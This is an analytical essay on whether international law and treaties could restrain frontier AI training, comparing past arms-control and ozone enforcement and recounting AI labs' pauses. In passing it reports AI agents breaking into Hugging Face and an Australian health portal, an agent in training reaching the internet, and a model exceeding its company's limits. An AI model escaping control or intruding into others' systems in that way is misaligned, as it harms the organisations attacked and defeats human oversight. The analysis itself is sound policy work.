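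Druzin and colleagues then combine precaution with the right to life, which binds states under both human-rights treaties and customary international law. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of experts that monitors one of those treaties, interprets the right as a duty to guard against reasonably foreseeable threats to life. In its view, a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities. A law on frontier training could reasonably follow the same outline. No country has such a law, so if their argument is right, every government that hosts this training is probably already in breach.

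### Vagueness, proof and foreseeability

A government accused of this could give several answers, many of which appear in the notes to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. One is that the precautionary principle may not be binding law outside environmental protection. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. A year later the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who takes a strong view of the duty, argued that in general international law it covers only the environment. More recent rulings have strengthened precaution, but mainly in environmental cases.

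Even if the duty exists, it is unclear what would satisfy it. Druzin and colleagues deliberately leave open what form regulation should take, and human-rights courts let states choose their own means. The United States could point to California's SB 53 and the White House Accord, and China to its security assessments. A judge who thought these measures inadequate would have to explain what else due diligence required, even though there is no generally accepted safe way to train the most capable models.

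Precaution can also be an argument against pausing. The American law professor Cass Sunstein has complained that its strong form forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because each carries some risk. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a precautionary case for continuing, calling Chinese models dangerous and saying that the best defence was for American labs to "continue at the frontier" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Druzin and colleagues reply to Sunstein that he himself accepts precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore the risk, but it doesn't help much when one government thinks the cautious course is to pause and another thinks it is to stay ahead.

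A state that complained about a training run would also have to prove that the host had failed to take care, using evidence that is mostly on the developer's own computers. In 2010, in a dispute over a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ held that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. Judge Christopher Weeramantry, dissenting in an earlier ICJ case, thought the burden should shift because the complaining state may not have access to the evidence. A foreign government would probably learn even less than METR's investigators, who had OpenAI's cooperation.

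Foreseeability may be the hardest part of establishing state responsibility. International Law Blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes two tests of causation. Factual causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the conduct. Legal causation also requires the connection to be direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding a state responsible. A loss of control in a Texas data centre might meet the factual test but fail the legal one if the host government could show that experts disagreed about whether it was possible. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds the rules on responsibility and compensation for cross-border AI harm inadequate more generally.

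The human-rights cases offer limited help here. One of the European rulings that Druzin and colleagues cite concerns a rubbish tip in Istanbul where a methane explosion killed 39 people. The court ruled after the explosion, and an expert report had warned the authorities about methane two years before it. They also cite a complaint by Torres Strait islanders against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The Committee found Australia had violated other rights of the islanders, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to act.

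After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the intrusion into the Australian health portal, no government that hosts frontier training can plausibly claim that escapes into foreign computers are unforeseeable. The case that states must supervise tests that carry this risk now looks fairly strong. The case that they must forbid a run to prevent extinction is much weaker, because it depends on a prediction that experts still dispute. The law professor John McGinnis argues that, given such disputes, regulators should wait until they know more. Vanuatu's ambassador answered the same suggestion about climate change in 1991: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." His objection to waiting is reasonable, but judges usually decide cases on proof.

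More modestly, a country could invoke precaution to defend its own regulations. Trade tribunals have allowed governments acting in good faith to base health measures on the views of a respected minority of scientists. A state that barred models produced by unsupervised training runs from its market could make the same argument if the exporting country sued.

### Who could enforce the duty?

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented, whether for that particular dispute, through a clause in a treaty, or by a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, after Nicaragua had used it to sue over American support for armed rebels, and China has none. Australia therefore has no obvious way to take either country to the Court over an escaped AI agent.

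A state's early consent to a court's jurisdiction doesn't guarantee that it will obey the court either. In May 1973 Australia sued France at the International Court of Justice over atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. The Court took 44 days to order France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory while the case continued. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and went on testing that summer. Forty-four days is fast for an international court, but 100,000 H100 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in two-thirds of that time. The pulp mill case took almost four years, long enough for about 50 such runs in a row.

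The UN General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion without the consent of the countries concerned. The court issued its climate opinion more than two years after the request. An opinion on AI wouldn't bind anyone, but it could settle whether the duty extends beyond the environment. National courts and legislatures might then rely on it.

Druzin and colleagues prefer human-rights bodies because, as they acknowledge, another tribunal with jurisdiction may be hard to find. This approach works better for some countries than for others. Someone could bring a complaint against Britain or France to the European Court of Human Rights. The United States has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but doesn't let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, which monitors it, and has never accepted the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights.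 China signed the Covenant in 1998 but hasn't ratified it.

An injured state can also take countermeasures, which means breaching its own obligations to the other state, such as by withdrawing a trade concession, to make that state stop breaking the law. This purpose makes the breach lawful if it meets the conditions in the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts widely follow. The injured state must normally demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response must be proportionate and can't involve force. If the other state turns out to have broken no rule, the countermeasure is illegal.

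Timing is a further problem with dangerous training runs. Under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. If the event is a loss of control over AI, other states would gain the right to respond too late. Governments could try to avoid this by relying on a duty that a host state can breach beforehand, such as the duty to assess risks or a duty the Human Rights Committee derives from the right to life. This argument seems legally defensible, but a government that suspended a trade agreement on that basis would be taking a considerable risk.

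A state can take unfriendly but lawful measures against another state even if that state hasn't breached any obligation. The Netherlands, for example, could stop exports of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. This would hurt a country that was building up its computing power over several years, but it wouldn't interrupt a training run on chips already installed. A small country that did this to a large one would also have to expect retaliation.

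The UN Security Council has the strongest powers. If it finds a threat to the peace, it can impose sanctions on a country or authorise force. This requires nine of 15 votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members, who include the United States and China. Each permanent member can therefore veto action over training on its own territory. The veto also limits the International Court of Justice, because a state that wins a case there has to ask the Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua won a case against the United States in 1986, and the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply.

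If its permanent members agreed, the UN Security Council could require every state to license large training runs, which would prevent developers from avoiding a ban at home by training in another country. There is a precedent from 2004, when the Council required every state to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups.

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on AI but does not prescribe policy. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can order a government to do anything. The panel could still help show that a harm was foreseeable, since a government would find it harder to plead ignorance of a danger that the panel had described.

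### What the United States and China have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The September meeting produced no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), but both governments published short texts. What each side has put in writing varies considerably by subject.

| Date | Subject | Record |
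|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Humans keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | White House statement and official Chinese summary |
| September 2026 | Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | White House fact sheet and Chinese State Council text |
| September 2026 | Communication channel for AI incidents | The same two texts |
| November 2026 | Humans always take part in military decisions that AI makes | Bessent's television interview |
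| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails", which Trump did not specify | Trump's press conference |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September texts side by side. They match closely except for the name of the technology, which the American version calls "super intelligence". Each has one sentence on the incident channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House didn't specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two countries were setting up. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

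The military understanding is even less formal. Bessent announced it on CNBC the day after the Shenzhen meeting, and VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included it. China's state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi in more general terms, as wanting the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The leaders did issue a written statement on nuclear weapons, a joint declaration with President Putin reaffirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports.

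A spoken promise can bind a state. The ICJ closed Australia's nuclear tests case in 1974 because French leaders had publicly said that the atmospheric tests would end, and it treated their statements as binding on France. But the speaker has to intend a legal commitment and make its content clear. When Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, he was summarising a private conversation, and he limited the promise to "major" military actions without defining them. It would be very hard to show that either country had broken it. The promise also doesn't cover training, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the race for AI supremacy would continue regardless.

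Trump has said that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they cost trillions of dollars in value. He has also said he opposes any form of "globalist regulation". These remarks are compatible with a hotline and some shared testing methods, but hard to reconcile with foreign inspectors in American data centres.

The incident channel could still considerably reduce the danger that one government mistakes an AI agent's actions for a deliberate attack. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might make that mistake, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely reason to use the channel. He adds that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents.

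Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, see this as the main weakness. Neither federal law nor the White House Accord specifically requires American companies to report safety incidents. China's government has wide authority over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. Much of that expertise is in private institutes that can't demand access to a company's best models. The US government's testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. The US government couldn't warn the Chinese government about an intrusion like the one in Australia before the developer noticed it, unless it found out some other way.

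## How well have treaties on other dangerous technologies been enforced?

The 2026 agreement between Trump and Xi is too vague to enforce. A treaty banning certain training runs would have to be much more specific. The closest evidence on how well it might work comes from treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments or companies have seriously violated all of these treaties, usually for years before outsiders could prove it. The treaties still seem to have done some good, but it is hard to measure how much.

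### What the statistics show

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest attempt so far to measure whether treaties work. The team searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, answered "Not really" when Nautilus asked him the title question of its article *Do International Treaties Work?*

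The team also compared four treaty mechanisms: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules, and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results, according to Poirier and Hoffman in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. That is discouraging for AI, because the duties governments have created so far are mostly about transparency and oversight. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results in the study and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and expect no penalty for ignoring them. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to do better, which is more encouraging for AI because an agreement could start with two countries.

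The finding on security treaties deserves less weight than the study's title suggests. The study covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it excludes the American–Soviet arms agreements, which most resemble a deal between the United States and China. It also pools Z-statistics, which divide each estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. That uncertainty is large when events are rare. If a treaty halved a country's chance of building nuclear weapons from 10 to 5 per cent, and a researcher compared 100 members with 100 otherwise identical non-members, the expected result would be five nuclear states against ten. That gives a Z of about 1.3, below the 1.96 that researchers usually require to call an effect significant. The world has only about 200 countries, so this method could fail to detect a treaty that halved the spread of nuclear weapons.

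Nobody can observe a world without the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) either. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses this problem. A companion CSIS article, *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, weighs other kinds of evidence and concludes that the treaty has at least made proliferation "harder to do and easier to stop". That article seems the better guide for nuclear weapons.

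### Easy treaties are easy to keep

Enforcement may also contribute less to treaties' success than it appears to, partly because governments might accept penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to keep. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) examines a related problem in response to scholars who had noticed that states comply with most treaties even though almost nobody enforces them, and concluded that enforcement matters little.

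Downs and his co-authors compare this to a school board member who attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by three-quarters. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. States also choose what to commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

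The paper therefore examines how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Many famous agreements are shallow. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The agreements at the end of the Cold War were much deeper, and one cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. But the Soviet system was collapsing by then, so we can learn little from them about treaties between two confident rivals.

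Downs and colleagues illustrate why depth matters with a model of two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. If a treaty cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, each country can deter the other from cheating by threatening to suspend the treaty for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat to abandon the treaty for ever can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the pattern is general.

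By this standard, the AI commitments so far are shallow. The six companies that signed the White House Accord had mostly made similar promises already, so good compliance would be almost no evidence that they, or their governments, would obey a ban on their most valuable training runs.

Downs and colleagues use the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the great powers' warships, as their example of a demanding treaty. Several of those powers cheated. Two American aircraft carriers each displaced nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations and did little about those it suspected.

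### Nuclear weapons: Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, bars all its members except five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects the other members' nuclear material. More than 30 countries have explored building nuclear weapons, and nine now have them.

Iraq cheated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while inspectors visited regularly. The IAEA checked the material that Iraq had declared, but Iraq worked on enriching uranium elsewhere for about a decade. Outsiders learned how far it had got only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. Even then, it concealed most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. The IAEA responded to the hidden nuclear work with the Additional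 Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors look beyond declared sites.

Inspectors detected North Korea's undeclared plutonium work early, but the response failed to stop it from building a bomb. Within months of first arriving in 1992, inspectors found from samples that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then agreed in 1994 to freeze its reactors in return for aid. After that deal collapsed, North Korea left the treaty in 2003, the only state ever to do so. It tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after inspectors caught it.

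Iran hid parts of its nuclear programme for about 18 years, until an opposition group exposed two sites in 2002. Sanctions followed, then a deal in 2015 that capped uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb.

The IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak printed in Persian, describes recent events in Iran. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had breached its obligations by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July an Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency. The IAEA and Iran agreed in September on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled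 the arrangement in November.

Inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power plant since a new war began in February 2026, Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By the IAEA's usual yardstick, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency hasn't been able to verify where the uranium is for about 18 months. That doesn't prove Iran is building a weapon, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he saw no sign of Iran rebuilding the bombed facilities, Asharq Al-Awsat reports.

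In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran is still a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). To leave, it would have to give three months' notice and claim that extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests (Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*). In November, members of Iran's parliament debated leaving (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)). They have drafted the necessary bills, but Iran's foreign ministry says the government has made no decision, according to the Russian-language site Vestnik Kavkaza.

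### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official keepers, built the largest biological weapons programme in history around the time it joined. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The full programme became known only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

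Britain and the United States then complained in private. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it, and no country imposed a serious penalty. The American government says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system of inspections for the convention, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories.

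The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who have verified the destruction of every stockpile that a member has declared. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Within a year it had given up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, despite the civil war there.

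But Syria hadn't declared everything. It also used chlorine as a weapon, which no treaty could ban outright because industry needs it. UN and OPCW investigators took 28 months to blame the government for a chlorine attack in April 2014. After a sarin attack in April 2017, the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base within three days. The investigators took only until that October to blame the government for the sarin attack, and Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate. The OPCW's members didn't suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, far more than he had declared.

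### CFC-11 and the ozone layer

CFCs are chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers once used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments required rich countries to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries, including China, by 2010.

In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, an American government scientist, reported that one of them, CFC-11, was disappearing from the air too slowly. CFC-11 has an average lifetime of about 50 years, so the atmosphere loses roughly 2 per cent of it each year. Scientists can work out emissions by adding this loss to the measured change in the total. Montzka's team found that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, which leaks from old foam and refrigerators alone were unlikely to explain. Campaigners visited Chinese foam factories, where some owners admitted using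 the chemical because it was cheap. In 2019 another team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half the increase, and possibly more, to eastern China. The Chinese authorities raided producers and users, and emissions from the region fell back to their earlier level that year.

This is probably the best example of enforcement among the four treaties, and it didn't require punishing China. The violators were private firms acting against their own government's policy, and once outsiders had located the source, the government had the power and enough reason to act. An AI treaty could be enforced the same way against a company that hid a training run from its government, but a government that had ordered the run itself couldn't be relied on to help.

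By 2012, the Montreal Protocol required some manufacturers to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, because it banned CFC production completely while they still found it profitable. Downs and colleagues had dismissed the treaty as shallow because most early cuts in CFCs came before countries ratified it, which is a fair criticism of the first version.

| Violator | What it did | How outsiders found out | Time until they did | What followed |
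|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Secret nuclear programme | Inspections after a lost war | About 10 years | Disarmament, sanctions, invasion in 2003 |
| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium | Inspectors' samples | About 3 years | Temporary freeze, withdrawal, nuclear test |
| Iran | Undeclared nuclear sites and material | An opposition group | About 18 years | Sanctions, the 2015 deal, air strikes in 2025 and 2026 |
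| Soviet Union | Secret biological weapons programme | A defector | 14 years after the treaty took effect | Admission in 1992, no serious penalty |
| Syria | Chemical attacks after joining | Victims, samples and investigators | 28 months to attribute the first attack | American strikes, loss of voting rights |
| Firms in eastern China | Making and using CFC-11 | Measurements of the air | About 6 years | Raids, and a return to earlier emissions |

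It took six years to notice the CFC-11 emissions. In that time, a developer with 100,000 H100 chips could complete about 75 training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

### Why inspectors are so often unwelcome

Most of these violations lasted because inspectors had no right to visit the sites involved. Governments seldom grant that right, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to what else inspectors would learn. Inspections that can confirm the absence of a weapon usually reveal other things too, such as where the air defences are weak, so a more convincing inspection is also more useful to a state planning an attack. Suspicion alone doesn't explain the refusals, because a state that intends to comply can prove it by letting the other side look.

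In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, the first state keeps a deal if

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \ge \lambda W - k$$

where $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, $\tau$ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded, $S$ is the benefit from the deal that a cheat stands to lose, $W$ is what the weapon would gain it, and $k$ is the cost of trying. Say $\lambda$ is 0.2, $S$ is 4 and $k$ is 0.2. If the weapon is worth 6, the watcher needs only a 6 per cent chance of detecting an unfinished effort. If it is worth 12, the watcher needs 44 per cent. A weapon that promises a decisive advantage therefore requires much better monitoring, which usually means inspectors on the ground.

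A state will refuse any inspection that makes attacking it too attractive. A deal is therefore possible only if the inspections it can safely allow are enough to reassure the other side, and often they aren't. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s mainly because it thought the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996, but it never let inspectors see enough to prove this, and the United States invaded in 2003.

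That case also exposes a gap in the model, which includes missed violations but not false alarms. American intelligence agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. An AI treaty would need some protection against the same mistake, especially if the response to a violation could include force.

Iran's present position looks much like Iraq's. Israel National News reports that Iran, Russia and China told the IAEA's board in November 2026 that inspections could fully resume only after the attacks and threats ended. Iran may be hiding other things, but a truthful report on where its uranium is would also show attackers where to strike.

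During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly avoided the need for inspections by limiting weapons that each could count without the other's help. They accepted inspections only when both thought little else would be exposed, as with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Political change may have helped too. Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as New Books Network describes it, argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or unrest can make such agreements possible. Coe and Vaynman count the naval limits of the 1920s among the successes because spies could check them. This is hard to reconcile with the cheating that Downs and colleagues describe, unless spies could count battleships but not weigh them. The difference matters for AI because counting data centres is much easier than measuring what they compute.

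Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst when the banned thing is small, quick to make, similar to civilian goods, or kept alongside other secrets. Most of these conditions apply to AI training. The data centre is large, but it holds the model's parameters, the company's training methods and its customers' data. If Chinese developers depend on American knowledge as heavily as Gan's model implies, a Chinese inspector who learned an American company's methods could shorten the American lead. In the United States, private companies own most of these data centres and the press reports on them, which makes inspection somewhat safer. China is more closed and its companies have closer ties to the government, so it would probably find inspectors harder to accept.

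In the same theory's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a country is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. Engineers can therefore aim to design inspections that reveal nothing else. But the result assumes that making the deal leaves the honest side no worse off militarily. A country that had paused its own AI research to comply would have lost months of progress by the time it caught a rival cheating.

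### What made control easier, and whether AI has it

The more successful treaties covered technologies whose inputs or products outsiders could detect. Enrichment plants are large, few and slow, and they shed particles that inspectors can collect with a cotton swab. CFC-11 drifts to monitoring stations in other countries. A big data centre is at least as easy to spot as an enrichment plant, but a forbidden computation leaves no residue, and chips training a model look much the same from outside as chips serving customers. The closest precedent may be biology, where the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. That precedent is discouraging, because the Soviet biological weapons programme continued for years under the treaty that banned it.

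Control was also easier when there were few suppliers. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and exporting countries have coordinated their controls on nuclear equipment since the 1970s. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan still sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a private network. Advanced AI chips come from an even narrower supply chain than nuclear equipment did, which is probably the biggest advantage an AI treaty would have. Chips also become outdated within years, whereas hidden plutonium barely decays over decades.

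Substitutes made it much easier to phase out CFCs. Manufacturers could switch to other chemicals at modest cost, and a fund paid for much of the change in developing countries. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons could still have nuclear power, and many had an ally's promise of protection. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general difficulty states face in limiting a technology's military uses without losing the civilian ones. With AI, companies could keep selling their existing models, along with new ones below the threshold, and that might be enough for many customers. But it wouldn't satisfy a developer or government whose goal is to have the most capable model, and there is no cheap alternative to offer them.

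Trade penalties helped make the ozone treaty work. It restricts trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside it, so countries that stayed out lost markets. Such penalties also help explain why trade treaties performed best in Hoffman and colleagues' results. A country denied market access suffers quickly, and the injured country can impose the penalty itself. An AI treaty could copy this by denying chips and cloud services to countries that refuse to join. This would work well against a middle-sized country. The United States and China can also hurt each other, but only by doing great harm to themselves, and the record of enforcement against powerful violators is poor. Iraq, Iran and Syria faced sanctions or bombs, while the Soviet Union faced diplomatic complaints over an illegal programme far larger than Syria's.

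A treaty on AI training would be harder to enforce for other reasons too. The ozone treaty bans particular molecules, and a laboratory can test whether a sample contains one. A ban on dangerous training runs would have to use an approximate measure such as FLOP, which leaves room for disagreement, both sincere and feigned. A finished model can be copied in hours and hidden on a few disks, so the destruction of a forbidden one is much harder to verify than the destruction of 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The CFC-11 violation was also reversible, since the ozone layer could absorb a few extra years of emissions, but there may not be years to correct a violation of an AI treaty before control is lost.

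However, a state that secretly violates an AI treaty takes a risk that most of these violators didn't. A government that builds a secret bomb can expect to control it, but a secret training run could produce a model that nobody can control, and the government that ordered it may be among the first victims. A government that believes in this danger has a reason to keep the treaty even when no inspector is watching.

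## Does believing in extinction risk restrain those who believe it?

A government's fear of its own model can substitute for inspection only if the fear changes what the government does. No government has acted much on this fear so far, so the best evidence comes from the people who run and staff the AI companies, many of whom have said publicly that AI could end humanity. Their fear has led to pauses of several weeks, but no leading company has dropped out of the race because of it. They may still be sincere, since someone who is afraid can have good reason to continue if they expect their rivals to.

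### What the believers have signed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from new technology, published a letter in which it asked every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab did. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded an AI company, xAI, the same year. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement didn't commit them to anything, and all three companies went on to train much more capable models.

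The Institute's statement of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, signed the statement, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

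Many of their employees signed a milder letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives also signed, and Willison (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, endorses the letter but notes that it asks only for the means to slow down later.

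Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for an actual slowdown. He had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly trained swarm would do. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought that gaining "even an extra year or two" for safety research by slowing down could greatly reduce the risk.

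Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, because models then couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. That argument is reasonable, but it also puts the slowdown at the stage when each month of lead is worth most to a company and slowing down is therefore hardest.

### What their companies have done

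Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, promised that the company would pause if it couldn't make its next model safe enough. In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The two positions are consistent, since both are offers to slow down if others do, but they don't restrain Anthropic while others keep racing.

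OpenAI's pauses began with the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. In August the company stopped some RL training for two weeks and kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. Just over three weeks after that run restarted, an agent in training got onto the internet, and OpenAI announced a broader pause.

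| When (2026) | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | RL training of models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and its riskier RL tasks | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
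| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can better detect misuse |

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the company's limits in internal tests. Shelving a release protects customers, but the model still exists inside the company. OpenAI has also proposed that a frontier RL run should continue only after its developer has made a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to go on. That would reverse the usual burden of proof, but it wouldn't restrain a developer much if the developer also judged its own case.

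Each of OpenAI's pauses followed a failure on its own computers or in its own tests, and the company decided when each pause could end. Anthropic's latest delay is better evidence that belief alone can restrain a company, because Amodei says no incident caused it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will start in January at the earliest, so that Anthropic can deal with safety and security concerns first. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company has moved dozens of technical staff to this work, plans to move more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

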